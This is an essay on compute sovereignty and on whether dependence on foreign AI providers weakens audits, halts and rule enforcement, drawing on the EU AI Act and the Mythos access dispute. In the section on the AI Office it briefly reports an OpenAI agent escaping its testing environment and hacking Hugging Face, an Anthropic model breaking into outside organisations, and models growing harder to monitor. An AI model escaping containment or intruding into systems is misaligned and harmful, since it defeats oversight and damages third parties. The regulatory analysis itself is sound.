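# Compute sovereignty and whether dependence on foreign providers weakens AI oversight

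## Compute, sovereignty and the powers that make up AI oversight

Compute is the specialised processing capacity that it takes to train and run artificial intelligence models. Compute sovereignty is a state's control over the compute it relies on. Since 2022 almost every Western democracy has adopted policies to gain more of it, as Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu report in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). Governments have several motives. They want a secure supply for domestic firms and researchers, they hope for growth, and they worry that a foreign power might read their data or cut off their service. Many also expect that control over compute will help them regulate AI. If they are right, a country that runs its AI on foreign companies' machines should find that AI harder to supervise. A great many countries are in that position: American companies alone operate about half of the data-centre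 projects outside the United States, measured by investment, on the rough estimate of Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*

### From the model to the electricity supply

A mid-sized state's tax authority might use a large language model to select tax returns for inspectors to examine. An American company developed the model. It runs in a data centre in the state, but another American company operates the centre, which uses American-designed chips. The inspector sees only a web page listing the selected returns.

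It takes several companies to produce the list. One of them, the developer, builds the model by passing very large amounts of text through thousands of accelerators, which are specialised chips for AI calculations. This process, called training, adjusts billions of numbers called weights, and the finished weights are the model. Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can run them, but the developer in this example keeps them private and sells access.

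That access runs through a cloud operator, a company that runs data centres and rents out their capacity. The largest operators, called hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China. When the tax authority (the deployer, or organisation using the system) sends a return to the operator's data centre, accelerators there run the model on it, a step called inference, and a score comes back. The accelerators draw megawatts of power, usually from the local grid.

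*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports that the American company Nvidia leads the market in chip design, TSMC of Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Even chips designed in the United States therefore depend on at least two other countries.

Training and inference need not happen in the same place. Cloud experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that a developer can usually send a training job to a distant data centre with little loss of performance, whereas a service that answers users can suffer noticeable delays when the server is far away. The tax authority's model may run a few kilometres from the ministry but have been trained a year earlier on another continent, where the state had no say in the process.

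### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Hawkins and colleagues divide compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors whose accelerators power them. The example state does well on the first and badly on the other two.

Hawkins and colleagues think the level that matters depends on what a government is trying to achieve, and each choice involves a trade-off. A country that attracts data centres gains security of supply but gives up energy, water and land. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats sovereignty as something a state can have over some parts of the technology but not others. It adds that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty.

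The three levels leave out the model and the electricity. The example state could replace the operator and the chips with domestic ones and still process its tax returns with an American model, knowing very little about how that model was trained. With electricity, the foreign operator often depends on the state, because it cannot move its data centre to another country's grid.

### Audit, halt, and set rules

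Who owns the computers that run an AI system is a separate question from what a government can do about that system. AI oversight consists of the powers to audit systems, halt them, and set and enforce rules for them.

Auditing a system means finding out how it behaves and why. The example state's data-protection regulator might run ten thousand old returns through the model, knowing the correct assessment of each, and check whether the model flags people in poor districts more often than their returns justify. Halting a system means making it stop, as when a court rules the scoring unlawful on Tuesday and the data centre has stopped scoring returns by Wednesday. Setting and enforcing rules means specifying in advance what requirements a system must meet and penalising violations. Parliament might bar public bodies from using any model whose developer will not disclose its training data,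 and let a regulator fine developers who disclose falsely.

An auditor needs access and information, some of which only the developer has. Halting a model requires someone who can shut it off, and enforcing a rule requires a penalty that the company would rather avoid. The tax authority can end its own use of the model by no longer submitting returns, but it would then have to work without the model, and the banks and hospitals that use the same model would be unaffected.

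Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that compute can give governments these powers because it is easier to observe and measure than data or algorithms, since it consists of large installations that need a physical location. A regulator could require compliance checks when a customer's algorithms and data arrive at a data centre. It could also demand an audit before training begins, or decide which systems may run on local machines. All of these measures require a data centre that the government has authority over.

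### Who has the right to give orders

International law distinguishes three kinds of jurisdiction. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains them using the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American reference work. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply them, generally through courts, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, generally through police. A state may make rules for something if it has a "genuine connection" to it. The Restatement recognises six kinds of connection, three of which matter most for AI.

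Territory is the most familiar basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders, so the host state, where the data centre is located, can pass laws covering the building, the machines and the staff.

A state can regulate its own people and companies abroad on the basis of their nationality. In the example, the United States is the supplier state, home to the companies that provide the model, the cloud and the chips. It can give all of them orders about what they do in the host state. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law on access to data, works this way.

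A state may also regulate conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect within its territory. If the developer's decisions in California lead to false accusations against taxpayers in the host state, the host state has a basis for regulating those decisions. The American Society of International Law treats effects jurisdiction as a form of territorial jurisdiction rather than a separate category. Under either classification, a state can regulate a developer that has no office there and make compliance a condition of selling in its market.

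So the same rack of chips can fall under the laws of two governments at once, or three if the people whose data it holds live in a third country. Richardson and colleagues describe operators as "jurisdictional hooks" through which a home government can claim jurisdiction over data centres abroad. They also warn that claiming jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily give a government control of it. Control depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

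Enforcement is also more limited by geography than lawmaking is. A state's police may not act in another state without that state's consent, so the host state can send officers into the data centre but not into the developer's headquarters abroad. This is why Lehdonvirta and colleagues regard territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and every state has it, however small.

### Authority without control

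Authority is the legal right to give an order. Control is the practical ability to get it obeyed. The political scientist Stephen Krasner used this distinction to take the idea of sovereignty apart. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separates four meanings of the word:

- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border. Authority does not come into it.
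- Domestic sovereignty covers both the authority structures within a state and their ability to regulate behaviour there.
- Vattelian sovereignty, which many writers call Westphalian, is the exclusion of outside sources of authority.
- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states.

A state can have one kind of sovereignty and lack another. During the Cold War, eastern European states had full recognition while the Soviet Union intervened deeply in their domestic institutions. Members of the European Union have used their legal sovereignty to voluntarily give up part of their Vattelian sovereignty by creating a common court. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods" and denies that there was ever a golden age in which states held the whole basket. Any sovereignty lost to foreign AI suppliers should therefore be measured against what governments could do before, rather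 than against complete sovereignty. Governments could often do less than the law suggested.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) sorts current AI policies by these four meanings of sovereignty. Rules that keep data inside the country aim at interdependence sovereignty. National language models aim at Westphalian sovereignty. South Korea's efforts gained impetus after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo territory as disputed, while the Korean government denies that any dispute exists. Neither policy does much to help a regulator test or stop the tax authority's model. For that, the regulator needs domestic sovereignty, in the sense of control, and will also need Vattelian sovereignty when the US government tells the American operator to do something the host state forbids.

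Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, concludes that India had the legal authority to ban child sexual abuse material on Instagram but lacked control over the systems that would have kept it out, because private companies build and run them. In February 2026 India required large online platforms to use automated tools that check whether content is AI-generated and catch unlawful material. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India directing users to child sexual abuse material, which suggests that the advertisements had passed the automated review. Within a day the government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content and to explain itself within a week.

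The conclusion seems right, but the case is weaker evidence about foreign dependence. The gap in oversight came from private operation, and an Indian company's moderation system might have been just as closed to the ministry. A government that moves its AI to a domestic private operator could face the same gap.

### The claim about dependence, and the case against it

Few writers make the strong claim that a state without its own compute cannot oversee AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues come close when they write that a nation's computational power equals, "to an extent, its political power", but their main claim is that states that host compute are better placed to impose their rules than states that do not. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that if a government has no capacity to fall back on, whoever controls the underlying compute, models or accelerators can disregard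 its rules just when they matter most. Yet it proposes only a deliberately minimal amount of control over hardware, mainly through pooled compute, to make a government's rules credible and its dependence reversible.

The weak form holds that dependence makes some oversight harder. For example, an audit may take longer, or a halt may work only if a foreign company cooperates. One clear case of a dependent state auditing and halting a foreign supplier's system and punishing the supplier would disprove the strong form. It would not disprove the weak form, because testing that form requires knowing how the same episode would have gone with a domestic supplier, which is much harder to establish.

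The view opposed to both is that market access is enough. Companies want customers, so a state that can shut them out can make them obey, wherever their machines are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues themselves list this as a separate route to enforcement, alongside US jurisdiction over the developers, and give the European Union as their example. The argument is plausible for a market that large but less convincing for a mid-sized state, because the developer could leave and lose little revenue, while the tax authority would lose its system in the middle of the filing season.

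Dependence on foreign providers might even help. Richardson and colleagues allow that foreign-operated data centres can benefit some countries, though they are referring to performance. Dependence might also help oversight, because a government that owns the data centre and uses the model inside it has to supervise its own work, and a regulator may find it easier to be strict with an outside company than with a government ministry.

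Suppose the tax authority's model begins to flag the wrong people. Can the regulator find out why, when the developer holds the weights and the operator holds the logs? If a court orders a stop, who at the data centre carries out the order, and what happens if the US government has told the operator to do otherwise? If parliament bans the practice that caused the problem, will the developer change its model, withdraw it, or ask its own government to put pressure on the host state? How many of these answers would change if a company from the same city owned the data centre?

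## Who hosts, operates and supplies the world's AI compute

A government that wanted a domestic company to run the tax authority's model would first need to find one with enough suitable machines. Hawkins and colleagues looked for AI compute at nine large cloud operators that together hold about 70% of the global market. Six are the American and Chinese hyperscalers. The other three, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, are European companies with mainly regional business. The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres near a particular city. Operators show customers which accelerators each region offers, so the researchers could map the regions worldwide from public information.

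ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine operators have 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread over 33 countries, offer AI accelerators. (*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the number of countries at 32.) Of the 33 countries, 24 have hardware suited to training models, and nine have only hardware suited to inference. Brazil is the only South American country on the list, and South Africa is the only African one.

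That leaves roughly 160 countries where none of the nine operators offers accelerators. Governments there cannot regulate these operators' AI compute as host states. Their banks and ministries can still buy AI services from abroad, mostly from American companies. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud computing exports. High-income countries bought about 84% of the American exports in 2023. Low-income countries bought almost nothing, so the poorest countries hardly depend on foreign clouds yet.

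Counting regions is a crude way to measure compute, since a region with a few old chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand new ones. In an earlier census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, from October 2023, China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22. But only nine regions in the world offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training, and eight of them were American and one was Dutch. Brazil and South Africa had one region each, and neither offered anything newer than a 2017 model. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked people at the hyperscalers how many chips each region held, but nobody was willing or able to give a number.

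In the newer census, the European Union has 27 regions with accelerators, one more than the United States, but the number of regions does not show how much AI compute each has. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) ranks the world's hyperscale locations by capacity. Of the top 20, 15 are in the United States and only one, Dublin, is in Europe.

### From territory to operator to chip

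Of the 33 countries on the list, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also have domestic operators, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Every cloud company with accelerators in Brazil, for example, is foreign.

This result partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample. All nine operators come from the United States, China or Europe, so no other country could have passed the test, whatever its own companies had built. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningfully to a country's compute. The census is therefore good evidence that a few countries' companies dominate the large public clouds, but weak evidence that Brazil has no domestic company able to run one model for one tax authority, which takes far less compute than training the model.

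Almost no country qualifies as sovereign if its chips must also be domestic. ITPro describes a "sovereign" AI cloud that Deutsche Telekom is building with Nvidia. The cloud would be located in Germany and run by a German company, but its accelerators would be American. A German tax authority that moved its model there would no longer be exposed to US orders to an American cloud operator, but it would still need American chips to expand or replace the machines.

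Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the five largest designers of AI accelerators, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Four of them (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the fifth, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's position is less secure than that comparison suggests, because its American rivals are growing fast. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000. A foreign government could use that competition to bargain over price, but switching from one American designer to another would not increase its sovereignty.

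### Who operates 775 projects outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the operator level directly, without limiting themselves to nine companies. In the spring and summer of 2024, they asked an AI search tool, Perplexity, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They took no data from the tool's summaries and checked every entry against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion.

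For each project, the researchers recorded up to 26 facts, including the operator, defined as any company that ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Companies that only supplied money or hardware did not count. Since the number of chips is public for few projects, the researchers used investment as a proxy for compute. The table shows each operator group's share of projects, by number and by value, with Richardson and colleagues' figures rounded to the nearest percent.

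| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China and abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for almost half of the investment, so they must be unusually large. Chinese operators have a much smaller presence abroad, concentrated in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Only five countries have both American and Chinese operators.

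Richardson and colleagues estimate that about 53% of investment is foreign-operated. They add the American and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese value is in China, where those companies are domestic. Excluding that domestic investment lowers the foreign share to about 49%. This small correction does not change their main conclusion that foreign companies often run the data centres a country builds at home.

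The wording of the search may matter more. The search was for sovereign projects "or partnerships with large companies" to build them, so it probably favoured projects that governments had publicised over ordinary commercial ones. It is hard to say whether that raised or lowered the American share. The total also includes plans, which can fail, and 12% of the projects had reported delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or similar setbacks.

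### How far US jurisdiction could reach

Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's compute the United States could claim jurisdiction over, through either its location or its operator's nationality. For location they used a figure from Synergy, a market research firm, that 54% of world capacity is in the United States. That leaves 46% abroad, of which American companies operate 48% by value:

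0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

So the US government might have a legal claim on about 76% of the world's compute. The figure rises to about 80% if we use the 56% share for AI projects instead. Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate, and it is worth testing how much it depends on its assumptions.

The biggest gap in the data is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. The formula treats all of it as non-American, which surely understates the American share. Some of these projects had not yet announced an operator when the researchers looked. If American companies run the same share of them as of projects with known operators, the American share abroad is 48/64, or 75%, and total American reach rises to about 88%.

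That number is too high because it gives China too little weight. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*, the source of the 54%, puts China at about a third of the capacity outside the United States, or roughly 15% of the world total. If American companies operate little or nothing in China, US reach cannot exceed about 85%. In the 775-project sample, the facilities that Chinese companies run in China account for only about 4% of the value. Richardson and colleagues warn that China deliberately underreports some of its computing projects.

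A better estimate would treat China separately. Without the Chinese-run facilities in China, American companies operate facilities that account for 50% of the sample's remaining investment, or 80% of the part with a known operator. Applying those shares to the 31% of world capacity outside the US and China gives a US reach of between 70% and 79%. The original 76% falls within that range mainly because the underestimate from missing operators offsets the overestimate from missing Chinese data centres.

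The 54% figure also covers only data centres run by hyperscale companies, which hold 44% of all data-centre capacity according to Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. It is therefore weak evidence about who hosts the government supercomputers and small national data centres among the 775 projects. It is also weak evidence about AI compute, because it measures megawatts of electrical load, which can power ordinary web servers as easily as accelerators.

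Investment is a similarly flawed measure of compute, because large buyers get discounts and construction wages are higher in some countries than in others. The data are also old for such a fast-growing industry, since the researchers stopped collecting them in 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly elevenfold every two years. Most of today's AI compute therefore came into service after the data were collected, although the researchers' list of planned projects will include some of it.

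### What the 2026 figures add

In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates that track where AI chips go, using customs records and domestic production data. It estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports from the same research that the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. He adds that China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the performance, because many of its chips are weaker models.

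By these figures, which suit the question better than megawatts, all countries other than the United States and China together account for 18% of AI compute. American companies operate projects representing between 56% and 75% of AI investment in the 775-project sample, depending on what one assumes about the unidentified operators. Those shares put US reach over AI compute at between 82% and 85%.

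| Share of compute in the US | Share that American companies operate elsewhere | Estimated US reach |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (Synergy Research Group) | 48% of everything abroad | 76% |
| 54% | 75% of everything abroad | 88% |
| 54% | 50–80% of everything outside the US and China | 70–79% |
| 72% (Epoch AI) | 56–75% of everything outside the US and China | 82–85% |

China's share is probably the least certain number here. Epoch AI estimates that through 2025, smugglers brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

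Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share overlaps with the 72% located in the United States, because many of the same machines count toward both figures. Only what the five companies own abroad adds to the 72%, and Epoch AI's ownership data do not show where the machines are, so the size of that addition is a guess.

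Governments elsewhere are trying to change these proportions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed projects meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI, excluding those of the United States and China. The number of projects rose from one in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that when the index first appeared, in April 2026, 32% of the projects concerned models and 9% data, which leaves about three-fifths for infrastructure. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

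The number of projects does not measure their size, and the United States is also building. It has almost half of the nearly 1,500 large data centres now planned worldwide, according to Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026). Government-backed projects can still depend on other countries. In the study by Richardson and colleagues, 537 of the 775 projects involved a foreign government or company in some role, and every AI project with published information about its GPUs used American designs. The new national projects may well give their governments more compute at home while reducing dependence on foreign operators only somewhat and on foreign chips hardly at all.

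### Claims that overlap

Of the 76%, 22 percentage points are in data centres that American companies operate abroad, where the host state also has authority. The remaining 24% therefore understates the share over which other countries have authority. A higher estimate of US reach abroad means that two governments could give conflicting orders in more places, but it doesn't reduce the host states' legal authority.

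A government whose AI runs on machines in the United States is in a worse position, because it has no territorial jurisdiction over the data centre and usually none over the operator based on nationality either. It can impose conditions only through its own deployers or through the company's wish to sell in its market.

Even where a claim exists, it may be hard to use. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host country before regulating a data centre there through its operator. They advise host governments to consider how much political capital they could use in such a dispute. For the wider supply chain, Liu and Turobov (2026) conclude in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor its factory establishes government control by itself. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain,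 but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. They link Vietnamese companies to one position but record four activities in Vietnam, including a foreign-owned industry that assembles and tests chips.

Location and ownership also reveal little about who is using the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they train and run their models on, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the compute they rent to the cloud companies that own it. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers can generally rent capacity outside China without breaking US export rules. That capacity counts towards another country's total. A regulator trying to find the machines behind the tax authority's scores would learn more from the authority's contracts than from any national total.

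## Testing AI models built by foreign companies

The data-protection regulator could learn from the tax authority's contracts which companies run the model and where, but it has to test the model to find out how it behaves. The American developer decides how much a tester sees, unless a law requires it to show more.

### What each kind of access reveals

Documents are the easiest thing to obtain. A developer's technical file can cover the training data, the risks the developer looked for and the results of its own tests, and an auditor can read it in any country. The file's weakness is that the developer wrote it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties in EU law rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute use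 and evaluation results.

With query access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The regulator could run its ten thousand old returns this way. If the model never makes a certain kind of error on them, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because the standard statistical bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. If the authority processes a million returns a year, the error could still affect up to about 300 taxpayers, or more if this year's returns differ from the old ones. Query access also reveals little about why the model flags someone, and the developer can log the queries and learn what the regulator is looking for.

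Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top, so a test of the public version measures the safeguards and the underlying ability together. An auditor who wants to know what someone could do with the model after getting past the safeguards needs a version with fewer of them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes Mythos 5.1 as a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, whereas the public Claude Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A regulator that tested Fable 5 for hacking skills might therefore end up measuring Opus 4.8.

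An auditor who has the weights can learn more, because they can run the model out of the developer's sight, examine the internal calculations behind a score, and retrain the model slightly to check for hidden abilities. Source code also helps, since it can show what the developer rewarded during training, but the model's behaviour comes from the weights.

A developer will want to know where the auditor keeps the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The auditor therefore needs secure premises, but they can be small. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on one or two servers with eight modern accelerators each. Skilled staff are harder to find. They have to devise tests that the developer hasn't already prepared the model for, and tell a real failure from a badly worded prompt.

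### The EU's route from a question to a fine

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to use the EU's new powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) ranks the powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

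Testing normally begins with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office can hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

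If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole Union. An alert from the scientific panel can start such an investigation. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel.

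Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not specify how far that access extends. The European Commission gave the details in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for testing. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Outside experts may run the tests if they are independent of the developer, and the developer may object to a particular expert.

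Under Article 101, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 3% cap also applies to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for those cases. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, share its preliminary findings, and give the developer at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 93 also gives the Commission powers to restrict or recall a model.

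This procedure is the same wherever the model runs. The duty to answer falls on the company or its representative, and the cap on fines is based on worldwide revenue, so a developer cannot lower it by selling less in Europe. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives the Commission a right to enter any developer's offices. The Commission would send the French developer Mistral the same requests as OpenAI, and punish a refusal with the same fine. Collecting a fine from a company with few European assets would be harder, but the large American developers presumably want to keep their European customers, which gives them a reason to pay.

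### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office also opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, who could supply information that developers would prefer to omit from their documents.

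Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests in more detail, drawing on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models against theft by humans or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company faces a fine if it ignores that too.

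The AI Office faced a harder test in October. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk's late-November newsletter, the office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

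Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". So four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not yet used its strongest audit power, access under Article 92, against either company over these incidents.

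It may also run into the limits of the Act, which exempts research activities. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), lawyers told Euronews that the incidents fall outside the Act because both happened during tests. Stanciuc's article gives the opposing argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters for oversight because a regulator that can only examine finished products will miss accidents that happen earlier. But the dispute is about what the Act covers, and it would be the same if the agent had escaped from a laboratory in Paris.

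Staffing is a more immediate limit. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The 60 panel members help, but they have other jobs. A team of this size can read documents from many companies or test a few models thoroughly, but probably not both at once.

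### Testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such powers. It tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, and its influence depends on the quality of its work and on whether developers want a credible outsider to check theirs.

For years, testing with the developer's consent looked like the better arrangement, because a tester can examine a model before release, when the developer can still fix what the tester finds, and nobody has to settle whether the law covers research. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way in 2026. Its results can also be uncomfortable for the companies. For example, ITPro mentions that AISI published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But a developer can decline testing without giving a reason, and AISI can only complain.

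### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix their software first. AISI also got access.

*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to the model. The US government had security concerns and opposed letting more organisations use it. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, suggested that Anthropic might want to use only the best outside testers and to limit bureaucracy and the risk of leaks. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had a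 proven record.

Anthropic also declined to appear before a committee of the European Parliament in early May, citing short notice. A few days later, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with briefings from its engineers. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes this as competitors positioning themselves as alternatives. This is slight evidence that a dependent government does better with two foreign suppliers than with one. The Commission, meanwhile, told Anthropic that it would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August.

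By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the talks then turned to how the European side could guarantee "secure access". A US order that month briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. AISI had not been able to test the model beforehand, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The *Financial Times*, cited by ITPro, reported that similar American organisations did get access. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. Anthropic has not confirmed why it left AISI out.

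About a week later, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* compares how long ENISA waited for each model. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA got it within about a week. It waited five months for Mythos from the first announcement, and about three from Anthropic's agreement in principle. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so it's hard to know how much the tests can reveal about the model without its safeguards.

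### Why some auditors got in

Every developer in this dispute was American and every auditor was European, so being foreign cannot alone explain why the outcomes differed. Greater legal power did not consistently bring greater access either.

| Auditor and model | Could its side legally demand access? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos preview, April | No | Access at launch |
| EU bodies, Mythos preview, April and May | Not yet | No access |
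| AI Office, GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Not yet | OpenAI offered access |
| AISI, Mythos 5.1, before 1 September | No | No access |
| ENISA, GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes, through the Commission | Access in about a week |
| ENISA, Mythos 5, September | Yes, through the Commission | Access after about three months of talks |

The auditors without legal power got access in two cases and failed to get it in two others. Both cases with legal power ended in access, which fits the view that the AI Act pushed companies to cooperate. But Anthropic made its offer two months before the Act's powers began in August, though it may have anticipated them. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. ENISA's access was voluntary in any case, and Article 92 powers belong to the Commission and its AI Office.

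AISI's reputation for competence probably explains part of the gap in April. It had a record of testing advanced models and the AI Office did not, and a developer worried about leaks has good reason to prefer an experienced tester. Officials inside the AI Office seem to have shared some of these doubts. LaCasse cites a Politico report that they thought it lacked the staff and authority to handle a major crisis. This cause is unrelated to foreign suppliers, since a French company with a model as dangerous as Mythos might also have hesitated to share it with the same 36 people.

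Security worries also explain some of the delay after June, when the two sides were discussing safe handling. But they cannot explain AISI's exclusion in September unless AISI's security had changed since it tested the earlier models, and there is no public sign of that.

Dependence did matter in the case of the US government, which opposed wider access to the preview and had leverage over Anthropic because it is an American company. It would have had far less leverage over a European developer. How much the opposition contributed is unclear. It did not keep AISI out in April, and the British officials who suspected protectionism in September had no confirmed explanation from Anthropic. Still, a foreign regulator that wants to test an American model may have to satisfy both the developer and the US government, whereas with a domestic model it would not need a foreign government's agreement.
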